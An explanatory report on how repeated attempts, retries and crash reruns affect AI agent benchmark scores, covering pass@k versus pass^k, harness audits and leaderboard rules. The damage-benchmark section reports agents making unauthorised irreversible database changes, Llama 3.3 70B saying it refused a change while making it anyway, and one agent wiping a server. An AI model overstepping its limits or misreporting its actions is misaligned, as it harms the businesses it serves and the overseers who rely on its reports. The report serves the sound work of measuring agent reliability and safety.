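Microsoft's ThinkingBox benchmark consists of 507 tasks at five fictional businesses, such as changing a hotel booking or processing a refund. A second model plays the customer or employee who makes the request. Every attempt starts from the same database, and an agent passes only if it leaves the records in the right state. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports that GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.36% of single attempts. Given 20 attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 91.12% of the tasks, but all 20 times on only 25.25% (128 tasks).

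Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, extend the results to 18 models and more than 180,000 attempts. Four of the models form two pairs with similar averages:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

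On single attempts, the difference in success rate between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is well within the margin of error. But Claude Opus 5 succeeds on every attempt at nearly twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 solves more tasks at least once. The contrast between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 is even greater.

The ranking depends heavily on the number of attempts. Claude Opus 5 has the highest single-attempt score of the 18 models, but it would come ninth if one success in 20 attempts were enough. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model than Kimi-K3, would overtake it by ten points despite succeeding on only 51.7% of single attempts.

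These figures also partly conflict with the Princeton group's finding that consistency has improved little. GPT-5.4 had mixed results on 334 of the 507 tasks, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did on only 129. But Kimi-K3 had mixed results on 408, so new models are not always consistent.

The "all 20" column counts only tasks the agent solved in all 20 runs. Li and colleagues' table lists 30.62% for GPT-5.4 instead of 25.25% because they use the (c/n)^k shortcut, which counts a task solved in 19 of 20 runs as 36% of a success.

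Passing 20 times in a row is a strict test of both the agent and the set-up around it. Li and colleagues count errors in the connection to a model as failures. If these errors caused 1% of attempts to fail, an otherwise perfect agent would pass all 20 attempts on only 82% of the tasks. The simulated user also words its replies differently from one attempt to the next, so the agent has to handle some variation in the conversation.

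The success rates in the "at least one of 20" column are hard to achieve in real work. The benchmark restores the database before each attempt, but a company would have to undo whatever each failed attempt had changed.

A retry would also require someone to notice the failure. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed a record, ended the conversation normally and received no error message from the last tool it used. A retry loop that treated these signs as success would accept about two thirds of wrong results.

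### More attempts do not replace more tasks

Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 62.8% to 70.2%. Li and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling the tasks, so it reflects how much the score might change with a different set of 507 tasks. With twenty attempts per task, luck on individual attempts accounts for at most about 2% of the variance, so doubling the number of attempts would barely narrow the interval.

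By contrast, the KTH calculation, which found that detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs, treats the 500 issues as fixed. A significant result then means that one agent is better on those issues, but it may not be better on others. This uncertainty is greatest for small task sets. The Princeton study used 26 airline tasks, so each one accounts for 3.8 points of the score.

These results may also not hold for the strongest current models. The KTH group used open-weight models well behind the current frontier, and the newest models in the original Princeton study date from late 2025. Even Thinkingbox, which includes Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, does not cover the strongest current models. The contrast between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra suggests that the gap between pass@k and pass^k can change quickly between generations.

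All three experiments also start each attempt from scratch, so their pass@k figures may not hold for agents that retry with the failed attempt still in their context.

### Changing the retry limit

In *DrSai*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how success depends on the retry limit in a working system of cooperating agents. The system, also called DrSai, analyses data from BESIII, a particle-physics experiment in Beijing. After an initial planning step, it splits each measurement into twelve sub-tasks. If a sub-task fails, the responsible agent can read the error message and try again. He, Jiang and colleagues ran ten measurement requests ten times with each of eight models, and compared sub-task success rates under retry limits of one, five and nine.

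The paper calls its lowest setting a "maximum retry limit" of one but also calls the results "top-1 accuracy", so the setting probably allows one attempt and no retries.

Most models improved as the limit rose, and several came close to a perfect success rate on most sub-tasks. With a limit of one, models did worst at writing the job configuration, the plotting and fitting instructions, and the final calculation script. Typical mistakes were handing the work to the wrong agent or using a variable name that wasn't in the data. Success rates on these sub-tasks rose substantially with limits of five and nine.

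Two older models gained little from a higher retry limit. DeepSeek-R1 often failed to call a tool at all, and extra attempts rarely fixed that. GPT-4o usually called the right tool but gave it invalid settings, and it could still fail after all nine retries.

Retrying sub-tasks can raise the success rate of a whole task much more than that of any one sub-task. Suppose a task has twelve sub-tasks that must all succeed, each with an independent 90% chance. The whole task then succeeds 28% of the time. Allowing one retry per sub-task, with the same 90% chance, raises the success rate of each sub-task to 99% and that of the whole task to 89%.

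The experiment cannot separate the benefit of trying again from the benefit of reading the error message. Separating the two would require another set of runs in which the agent retried without seeing the message.

The success rates are also weak evidence that the physics is right. For a sub-task, the software checks that the agent's messages contain the required fields and correctly structured settings. A whole measurement counts as a success if DrSai produces both a distribution plot and a fitted plot. In a separate validation on simulated data, most results were close to the known correct values, but DrSai overestimated the rate of one particle decay by 55% because other processes had contaminated the sample. A higher retry limit would not correct this kind of error, because no step would fail and trigger a retry.

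### Damage that appears only on some runs

A failed attempt can also do harm. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) introduces AgentRelBench, which measures how often agents make irreversible changes that their task did not authorise. The benchmark has 20 tasks in a simulated business environment and compares the database before and after each run. Khurdi made 2,128 runs with nine models, usually eight or 16 per task for each model and up to 32 on one task.

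No model caused damage on every run of any task. The highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. A single run can therefore miss a dangerous combination of model and task.

Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage some of the time, so they do not represent ordinary work. In the three models Khurdi reserved for the main test, only five combinations of model and task produced any damage. None of the five produced damage on every run, but with so few cases, that is compatible with a true share as high as 45% of damaging combinations.

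One task required the agent to stop before making a change that a review board had not approved. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the experiment, completed it correctly in 27 of 32 runs and caused damage in the other five. At that rate, the chance of seeing no damage in k runs is (27/32)^k:

| Runs | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 18 | 4.7% |

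A single audit would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it would take about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Both figures are rough because they are based on only 32 runs. The 95% interval for the damage rate is 5.3% to 32.8%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from eight to about 55.

Among the models Khurdi used to develop the benchmark, 13 combinations caused damage, and a single run of one of these would miss the damage 80% of the time on average. The miss rate is probably higher for risky tasks in general, because the calculation included only combinations that Khurdi saw cause damage at least once. A task with a 5% damage rate would look safe in eight runs about two-thirds of the time.

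Stopping a safety test at the first clean run is the same error as stopping a retry loop at the first success. If each run has probability d of causing damage, and a tester repeats the test up to K times until a run is clean, the agent passes with probability 1 − d^K. An agent that causes damage in 75% of runs passes a single test 25% of the time, but passes within five tries 76% of the time.

A tester can make this error without discarding a bad result. One who stops because the first run was clean never learns whether the next run would have caused damage. A claim that an agent is safe to use repeatedly covers all of its runs, so it is closer to pass^k than to pass@k.

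Stopping at the first damaging run is reasonable for testing whether the agent can cause damage at all, because one such run proves that it can. It is a poor way to estimate how often damage happens, because the estimate, one divided by the number of runs, is too high on average, as it is for a retry loop. If the true rate is 5 in 32, or about 16%, the estimate averages 34%.

An evaluation can also mistake a damaging run for a success. On the task that required the board's approval, the simulated environment's test passed 19 of the 39 damaging runs that Khurdi reports, because it checked only whether the agent had reached certain goals. A retry loop using that test would have stopped after such a run and recorded the task as solved. Reading the agent's messages would not always have revealed the damage, because in 12 of 16 runs Llama 3.3 70B said it had refused to make the change but made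 it anyway.

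## Audits of evaluation software: reruns after crashes and timeouts

Many evaluators rerun attempts that crashed, though few would rerun wrong answers until they came out right and report the results as first attempts. They rerun crashes because a lost connection or a dead server seems unrelated to the agent. This is harmless if crashes affect good and bad attempts equally often. If crashes affect bad attempts more often, rerunning them removes failures from the record and raises the score, even though nobody has checked the answers.

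### The arithmetic of rerunning only the errors

Suppose an agent would succeed on a share p of its attempts if nothing ever crashed. Attempts that would have succeeded crash with probability e₁, and attempts that would have failed crash with probability e₀. Each attempt then has three possible endings:

- it finishes and succeeds, with probability p(1 − e₁)
- it finishes and fails, with probability (1 − p)(1 − e₀)
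- it crashes, with probability pe₁ + (1 − p)e₀

If the harness reruns every crash until an attempt finishes, only the first two endings remain, in the same proportion as before:

- score after reruns = p(1 − e₁) / [p(1 − e₁) + (1 − p)(1 − e₀)]

Suppose an agent would succeed on 50% of attempts if none crashed (p), and crashes interrupt 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded (e₁) and 25% of those that would have failed (e₀). Then 47.5% of attempts finish and succeed, 37.5% finish and fail, and 15% crash. If the harness reruns crashed attempts until they finish, the score is 47.5 / 85 = 55.9%, which is 5.9 points too high. If it allows only one rerun and counts a second crash as a failure, the score is still 54.6%. If it counts every crash as a failure without rerunning, the score is 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low.

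Reruns multiply the odds of success (successes per failure) by (1 − e₁) / (1 − e₀), which in the example is 0.95 / 0.75, or about 1.27. When e₁ equals e₀, the factor is 1 and there is no bias, however common crashes are. With both rates at 15%, reruns give exactly 50%, while counting crashes as failures gives 42.5%. Reruns can also lower the score. If solving a task takes heavy computation and giving up takes none, attempts that would have succeeded may crash more often than those that would have failed.

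Rare crashes can distort the score only slightly either way. If a share c of all attempts crash, reruns can raise a success rate of p to at most p / (1 − c), which happens when every crashed attempt would otherwise have failed. For the 50% agent and a crash rate of 1%, the maximum is 50.5%.

The 47.5% figure is correct as a measure of how often the whole set-up delivers a right result, crashes included. If the target is the agent's success rate without crashes, an evaluator who doesn't know e₁ and e₀ can still bound it by counting every crash first as a failure and then as a success. In the example, this gives a range from 47.5% to 62.5%, with a width equal to the crash rate. Khurdi reports such a bound for harmful changes to a database. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused no damage in 16 runs of one task, but six of those runs ended in errors, so the upper bound is 6 in 16.

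The formula treats all tasks alike, so it gives the same score whether crashed attempts are rerun or dropped. The scores can differ when tasks vary in both difficulty and crash rate. Suppose the agent always solves half of the tasks, where 5% of attempts crash, and never solves the other half, where 25% crash. Rerunning each crashed attempt on the same task gives exactly 50%, because new attempts at the tasks it can't solve also fail. Dropping the crashed attempts gives 55.9%, because the tasks it can't solve lose more of their attempts. Rerunning is therefore safer than dropping, since it biases the score only if crashes are correlated with failure among attempts at the same task.

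Evaluators sometimes drop whole tasks. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure challenges led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini. An agent that solves 70% of 477 problems would solve between 66.8% and 71.4% of all 500.

### Why random interruptions favour short attempts

A fault that occurs at a random time is more likely to interrupt a long attempt than a short one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this problem in training. The models generate responses on a shared cluster and then learn from them. The cluster's scheduler may interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one, and hardware often fails. The report calls it "mathematically incorrect" to regenerate interrupted responses from scratch, because short responses would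 be more likely to survive and the model would drift towards producing them.

DeepSeek's engineers avoid the bias by saving each token as the model generates it, so an interrupted response continues from where it stopped. Regenerating the response with the same random seed would also work if the software were fully deterministic, but it would repeat computation. For agents, the system also logs every command and its result. When an interrupted task resumes, the system replays the logged results, because rerunning the commands could cause errors if, for example, one had already changed a file.

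Grabowski, in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*, measured the effect on real text. He had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100,000 short works, each in a randomly chosen form: a one-line poem, a haiku, a limerick or a novel chapter. About 73% were haikus, averaging 15 words, and 11.5% were chapters, averaging 503. He then simulated interruptions at a constant average rate of one per 31 seconds of generation, so a request that takes t seconds fails with probability 1 − e^(−t/31). The failure probability is 7.4% for a typical haiku, 31.0% for a typical chapter and 10% over all requests. He replaced each failed request with a new one until one finished.

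| | No interruptions | Interruptions and reruns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 73.5 words | 59.4 words | −19.2% |
| Texts of 600 words or more | 2,904 | 1,961 | −32.5% |
| Novel chapters | 11,499 | 8,919 | −22.4% |

The formula for reruns predicts this result if we replace "succeeds" with "is a chapter". If chapters make up 11.5% of the total and the crash rate is 31% for chapters and 10% overall, the formula gives about 8,800 chapters.

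Grabowski warns that reruns could distort a benchmark, because a long request may be stuck in a reasoning loop or heading down a wrong path, and a rerun gives the model a second chance. Suppose an agent's successful attempts take one hour, its failed attempts take three, and interruptions arrive on average once every ten hours. Then 9.5% of would-be successes and 25.9% of would-be failures are interrupted, and reruns raise a 50% success rate to 55.0%. The chance of interruption depends only on how long an attempt runs. If successes took three hours and failures one, the same interruptions would lower the score to 45.0%.

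### What crashes agents in practice

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* has some evidence on which attempts crash. The company's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and found that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which attempts run. Their system reserved the recommended amount of memory for each task and killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The sandbox provider behind the public leaderboard let containers exceed that amount temporarily.

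They then ran the same Claude model under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement.

Most of that gain did not come from rescuing crashed attempts. Between the strict setting and the threefold one, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the change in score was within the noise. Anthropic reports that most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits "would have failed regardless", because the agent was not on the way to a correct solution when it hit the limit. In the notation above, e₀ was larger than e₁. If every crash had hit an attempt that would have failed, then with a 5.8% crash rate, rerunning each crashed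 attempt until it finished would raise a true 50% to 53.1%. This is an upper limit, and an agent that runs out of memory on a task may well do so again. But Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless both agents ran on documented and matching set-ups, and this increase is about that large.

Above the threefold setting, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory made new approaches possible, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. The engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, although they did not formally measure this. If so, a task that crashes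 at a busy hour and is rerun at a quiet one is tested under different conditions the second time.

Small omissions in a task's software can matter as much as memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs that Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, made to Terminal-Bench 2.0. One repair installed a package whose absence had crashed the Claude Code agent. Z.ai reported that its environment repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

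Time limits end far more attempts than memory-related crashes do. In tests of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts had run out of time. The share was 68% for agents using Claude Code and 18% for those using Gemini CLI. The researchers graded each timed-out attempt on the state the agent left behind, and 11.8% passed.

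Those figures show why rerunning timeouts is risky. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of its attempts, half of its failures are timeouts, and 11.8% of its timed-out attempts still pass. If all tasks were equally hard, rerunning every timeout until an attempt finished would raise the score to about 65%. The real increase would be smaller because timeouts tend to recur on the same tasks, but still much larger than the gaps between most neighbouring agents on a leaderboard. Harbor prevents this by not retrying agent timeouts by default.

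Whether a run times out also depends on the time limit the evaluator chose. When Buchanan and colleagues extended the limits up to 32-fold, a 20-point gap between two kinds of agent software running GPT-5.4 closed, and a 30-point gap with GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5, mostly because the slower software had needed more time. The Terminal-Bench team has since given every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. It set memory and processor limits by Anthropic's method, running tasks with plenty of both and then picking a setting that doesn't affect the final scores. The remaining errors are largely model refusals and responses that exceed the maximum length. Both are the model's own behaviour, so there is less reason to rerun those attempts.

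### A rerun rule hidden in a harness

Evaluators may not know that their software reruns attempts. Khurdi built AgentRelBench, the damage benchmark from the previous section, on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated business environment. After two unpleasant surprises in the EnterpriseOps-Gym harness, he read every relevant file and listed each place where the code catches an error, retries after one, replaces a missing value with a default or drops a result. He found 76 such places in 22 files, 40 in that harness and 36 in his own code.

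In 41 of the 76 places, the error either stopped the program or appeared in the saved records. Another 24 gave no sign of the error, three hid it from the agent but recorded it, and eight were trivial. Khurdi counted 29 possible effects of the errors hidden in these ways and classed only 11 as harmless. The other 18 could hide a failed tool or a failed run, or corrupt the results, although other safeguards would have caught several of them. In one of these more serious cases, the harness responded to any error by rerunning the whole attempt with a fresh seed, up to five times, and kept the last result. Anyone who left this rule in place could report the last of several attempts as if it were the only one. The harness's scoring code also left out files that contained errors.

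The rule could have hidden most of the damage in one of Khurdi's test cases. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model attempted a task about reassigning support cases 16 times. Nine runs ended in errors, all after making unauthorised changes to the database, and one of the seven runs that finished normally also made such changes. Khurdi therefore counts 10 damaging runs in 16, or 62.5%. With up to five tries after each error and only the last one kept, the expected damage rate would have been about 19%, because cleaner runs would have replaced most of the damaging ones.

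Khurdi fixed the problem by setting the number of tries to one, and added a check that stops the program if a later version of the harness renames the setting. He argues that the rule did not corrupt the runs he had already collected, because a rerun caused a mismatch between his run counter and the harness's folders, which produced a visible error. This error occurred twice in the pilot, and he set both runs aside.

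Khurdi was also surprised to find that when a tool failed, the agent received an empty result instead of an error message. This did not affect how he measured damage, but it could change what the agent did next. He also found that a brief infrastructure fault could have started the agent with no tools. The harness would then have recorded an agent that did nothing, which would have lowered a success rate. The program now stops if this happens.

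### Repeating one call inside an attempt

Khurdi left another retry in place. If a request to the model fails, the software sends it again after a short random delay, up to three times in total. He gives three reasons for judging this harmless:

- The repeat happens within one attempt, so each attempt still counts once. The retry is part of the system under test.
- It does not hide a failed attempt. If all three requests fail, the harness records the attempt as an error.
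- It does not choose or average between finished attempts.

He cautions that the rule applies to every kind of error and that each repeat draws a new random response, so the agent may act differently than it would have without the fault. The software also keeps no record of these repeats.

His argument is sound for the reliability of the complete system, since a customer's software would probably retry in the same way. It is weaker if the evaluation is meant to measure the model's own behaviour. The DeepSeek warning concerns this kind of retry, in which a single request breaks off and starts again, and a long response is more likely to break off than a short one. Rare faults have a tiny effect on any one call, but if one call in a thousand fails and an attempt makes 200 calls, 18% of attempts contain at least one replacement response. Without a record of the retries, nobody can check whether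 those attempts did better than the rest.

### What the written policies say

Published policies differ mainly in where they draw the line between a fault to repeat and a result to score.

Users of Inspect can choose how it handles errors. By default, according to UK AISI's manual, the whole evaluation stops at the first error. A user can instead tolerate a number or share of errors, in which case the failed attempts get no score. A second setting reruns failed attempts a chosen number of times and keeps a record of the original errors. A third scores failed attempts on whatever state the agent had reached, which suits evaluations where a crash is a meaningful failure. If a user combines the last two, Inspect scores only the final attempt. Refusals do not count as errors unless the user says so.

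Checking whether retried attempts have different results from the others, as the manual advises, can catch some problems, such as a bug that affects only certain inputs, but it cannot detect the bias in the basic example. There, attempts that finish the first time and attempts that finish after a rerun both succeed 55.9% of the time, which is 5.9 points too high. The check doesn't show how the crashed attempts would have ended. An evaluator can get closer to knowing this by switching reruns off and scoring crashed attempts as they stand, or by reporting the score with every crash counted as a failure next to the score after reruns.

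Inspect's manual also describes how reruns can go on forever. A few attempts hang, someone kills the program, and the next run starts the same attempts, which hang again. UK AISI added an option that closes such attempts as errors. A companion setting prevents this if too many attempts were unfinished, since a provider outage would then be a more likely cause.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent three attempts at each of 12 tasks in running computer systems, such as restoring power to a server or repairing a storage cluster. If the test system fails to start, the researchers leave the attempt unscored and rerun it, but once the agent can act, the attempt counts. The checker still grades the system after a timeout or a crash, and an attempt that leaves the system too damaged to grade gets zero.

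Reruns before the agent starts are outcome-blind, because the agent has not yet done anything that could affect them. Gao and colleagues point out that limiting reruns to this period also prevents an agent from getting another try by breaking its own environment. Agents do break things in these tasks, and one wiped a server to force it to rejoin its cluster. However, the rule also counts a real hardware fault halfway through an attempt against the agent.

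Khurdi uses a similar rule, including a run in his total once a request has reached a model. He left out one batch because the provider returned a "not found" error for all 16 attempts.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan and colleagues analyzed why agents fail, using only attempts that passed, finished with a wrong answer or ran out of time. They excluded the rest, about 27% of all attempts, as infrastructure errors, which included provider interruptions, login errors and sandbox crashes. A failed login can hardly depend on the agent's work, but a sandbox crash may. If half of the attempts they kept had passed, the success rate over all attempts could be anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%, depending on how the excluded ones would have ended. The filter is useful for a breakdown of outcomes, where including login errors would be misleading, but it would make a leaderboard score very uncertain.

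| Source | Reruns | Scores | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (Inspect) | Any error, if the user turns this on | Errors, if the user turns this on | Errors, if the user only tolerates them |
| Gao and colleagues | Failures before the agent starts | Everything afterwards, with zero if grading is impossible | Nothing after the agent starts |
| *PAST-Bench* | Nothing | Timeouts and crashes, as zero | Nothing |
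| Buchanan and colleagues | Not part of the analysis | Passes, wrong answers and timeouts | All other errors, about 27% of attempts |

Depending on the policy, the agent at the start of this section could score anywhere from 47.5% to 55.9%. Each score would be arithmetically correct, and a reader who saw only the score could not tell which policy was used.

The *PAST-Bench* rule is the simplest to apply because nobody has to work out why an attempt crashed. It is also more reliable for comparisons than for individual scores. The benchmark runs each agent with and without its saved memories under identical settings, so if crashes are equally common in both conditions, they lower both scores and have little effect on the difference between them.

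Some evaluators report no score when the infrastructure fails. The *DeepSeek-V4* report leaves some results for two rival models blank because the providers' services were too busy to respond, and it omits GPT-5.4 from its tests of long inputs because many requests failed. Leaving out these results avoids the bias, but readers don't learn how the models perform on those tests.

If a rerun is made weeks later, the model may also have changed. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports that on 19 September 2026 a provider silently redirected requests for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to a newer model. A planned rerun fell after that date, and the study excludes it from every analysis. If the provider had not returned the new model's name with each response, the rerun could have mixed two models' results under one label.

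*Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) shows how to use late reruns openly. The plan for its timing experiment was 25 blocks of three runs under heavy load, but one run in each of two blocks failed the protocol's checks. The main result uses only the 23 complete blocks. The paper keeps the two failed runs in the record and uses their later replacements only in a separate analysis, to test whether including them would change the conclusion.

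### Who decides that the infrastructure was at fault

Rerunning infrastructure faults but not agent failures requires someone to decide which is which, and the cause of a crash is often a matter of opinion. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Anthropic found that some AI models start by installing a full set of data-science packages, which under tight limits exhausts the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. An engineer could call the crash an infrastructure fault, because more memory would have prevented it, or an agent failure, because the agent could have used less memory.

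Software can decide whether to rerun a task without knowing the score, but a person wrote its rules. Harbor sorts errors by type and by default never retries certain ones, including agent timeouts, its own checker timeouts, missing or unreadable result files, and safety refusals. Once the user allows reruns, an error that nobody classified in advance is eligible for one. *Benchmarks as Software* excludes such errors from the results, and InfraBench counts them against the agent if they occur after the run starts.

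People are also more likely to look for faults when a score disappoints them. Most large evaluations contain some infrastructure errors, so an evaluator who wants a reason to repeat a low-scoring run will usually find a real one. Suppose the 50% agent takes a 500-task benchmark, and the evaluator repeats the whole run only if the first score is below 50%, in which case they report the second score. The reported score averages 50.9%. This bias is small, but it arises even if everything the evaluator says about the faults is true, and it grows if the evaluator repeats the run more than once.

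Anthropic began its investigation partly because its scores did not match the public leaderboard and partly because its error rates were high. It handled the mismatch well by measuring all six resource settings and publishing the differences. A team that stopped at the first setting to give the expected score would have learned much less, but its published number would have looked just as precise.

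*PAST-Bench* made a similar choice about time limits. Most agents in its comparison had 300 seconds per task, but one, which splits its work among several sub-agents, often ran out of time, so *PAST-Bench* raised that agent's limit to 1,200 seconds. The paper discloses the change and does not present the comparison as a contest between equals, but the decision to raise the limit came after seeing how the agent performed under the old one.

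Before testing the main models, Khurdi committed in writing to discarding and rerunning any combination of model and task in which more than 20% of runs ended in errors. Two combinations in the main test exceeded that limit, including the Mistral case with nine errors in 16 runs, and he kept both. Excluding them would have raised his headline figure, the chance that a single run misses a damaging combination, from 57.5% to 62.5%. He argues that such a plan should prevent researchers from dropping inconvenient cases after seeing their effect. But the plan required him to rerun these cases, and he decided not to when he already knew the results. His decision is easy to trust because it worked against his own finding and he reported it in full. Readers could not put as much trust in a decision that went unreported or favoured the agent's developer.

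In clinical trials, such judgements are made by reviewers who do not know which treatment a patient received. An evaluator could similarly have someone classify crashes from the logs without seeing the agent's name or the current score. The blinding would be incomplete, because the reviewer may recognize the agent's style from a log and can often tell whether it was close to a solution before the crash. A reviewer who can see that an attempt was going badly can roughly judge whether a rerun would help.

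## Published scores that rest on several attempts

Most people see an agent's success rate on a leaderboard or in a model announcement. These published scores follow different rules about how many attempts are required, who may choose among them, and how much the developer must disclose.

### What the leaderboards require

SWE-bench directs submitters to a separate repository for its rules. The website of the coding tool Aider (2024) reported in May 2024 that the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard accepted only pass@1 results that did not use the dataset's hints. That account is second-hand and more than two years old, so the current rule may differ.

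The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard accepts "multi-rollout and review type systems", which make several attempts at an issue or review their own patches, and SWE-bench calls them "totally valid". These systems can comply with a pass@1 rule if the rule counts only the patch an agent finally submits, not the ones it tried and rejected.

SWE-bench has a second ranking for comparing models, in which every model runs in the same simple loop with only a command line. Since release 2.x, the loop no longer sets the temperature to 0, and models issue commands through tool calls instead of plain text. SWE-bench warns that results from 2.x are not necessarily comparable with those from the earlier release.

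Martinez and Franch (2025), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, examined all 178 entries then on the Lite and Verified leaderboards, which came from 80 distinct approaches. Submitters did not have to explain how they got their results, so the researchers searched papers, blogs and LinkedIn posts for descriptions. They defend leaving disclosure optional because it lets companies take part without revealing trade secrets, but it also means that readers often cannot tell how many patches an agent generated for each one it submitted.

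Terminal-Bench has stricter rules. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* lists the usual requirements: at least five attempts at every task, standard time and resource limits, complete results, and in some cases full logs of the successful attempts. The five attempts make the average more precise. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a guide to running the benchmark in Inspect, the final accuracy is the mean pass rate across repetitions. The published figure therefore estimates pass@1, not pass@5.

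Harbor also lets developers combine several batches of attempts into one submission, and it gives "rerun failed tasks" as a reason to do so, without defining "failed". If the word means only crashes, the bias is the same as for any rerun after a crash. If it also includes wrong answers, the score can rise even though nobody discards an attempt. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on every task and makes five attempts at each. Its developer then adds five more attempts on every task with two successes or fewer. Averaging the attempts within each task and then across tasks gives an expected score of 54.7% instead of 50%, because only the tasks with unlucky initial results get more attempts. Submitted batches become public, so an outsider could check whether some tasks have more attempts than others.

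Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OpenBlock Labs gave its agent, OB-1, 30 minutes for every task. This exceeded the benchmark's time limit on 75 of 80 tasks, and extra time leaves room for more retries within an attempt. Terminal-Bench withheld the score, and OB-1 regained first place after a run with the correct limits.

Princeton University's *HAL*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, runs agents from many developers through one standard harness. It publishes full encrypted logs, including every call to a model, which readers can decrypt and check for retries. The team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

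### What model developers report

The coding scores in Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are averages over five trials unless otherwise noted, according to Digital Applied (2026). The card's scores for competitors come from those companies' own publications, so a table can show a five-trial average next to a score produced under different rules.

Fable 5's scores also involve an unusual kind of retry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, but when a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over. Digital Applied reports that this happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench attempts. R&D World (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores of 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88.0% for Mythos 5. If every attempt that switched models counted as a failure, Fable 5 would score between 63.4% and 79.1%, depending on how many of those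 attempts succeeded.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both versions of the score for a later model. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with help from two older models, and 79.03% when Vals AI counted the assisted tasks as failures. The older models assisted on 23 of the 267 tasks, and the difference between the two scores implies that 16 of those 23 succeeded.

An evaluator could adopt this retry policy unintentionally. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that after a flag, the Claude Code agent switched models automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log entry. Through Anthropic's API, the same flag produced a refusal, and the evaluator had to decide whether to retry with Opus 4.8 or record a failure.

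Some announcements have included scores obtained by selecting among parallel attempts. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gave Claude Sonnet 4 two scores on SWE-bench Verified, 72.7% and 80.2%. For the higher score, the software generated several patches per issue, discarded those that broke the repository's visible tests, and used a scoring model to choose from the rest. It did not use the hidden tests. Google's 2025 results for Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly listed 59.6% for a "single attempt" and 67.2% for "multiple attempts". In both cases, readers could tell which score involved selection.

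OpenAI continued to leave out some tasks after o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the company also used 477 of the 500 for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but all 500 in later releases. Epoch AI itself uses 484, leaving out 16 problem tasks. It checked another organisation's results for GPT-5 Mini and found that excluding those 16 would have changed the score from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one model had solved 11 of the 16, so they were not especially hard. Excluding other tasks could have a larger effect, but here the effect was far smaller than the gain from selecting among attempts.

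### When several attempts count as one

A developer can hide a retry loop in a few lines of code, with a program that calls an agent up to ten times and returns the first result the agent marks as successful. Anyone who tests the program makes one request and gets one answer, so its score looks like pass@1. Critics of multi-attempt entries say this makes the pass@1 label meaningless, because a developer could present any pass@k score as pass@1 in the same way.

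Defenders reply that users care how often a request leads to a good result, not how many drafts the agent discarded. They can also point out that retries are hard to distinguish from ordinary work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found that on two scientific benchmarks agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call, even when they solved the task. A rule against trying anything twice would therefore disqualify nearly every agent.

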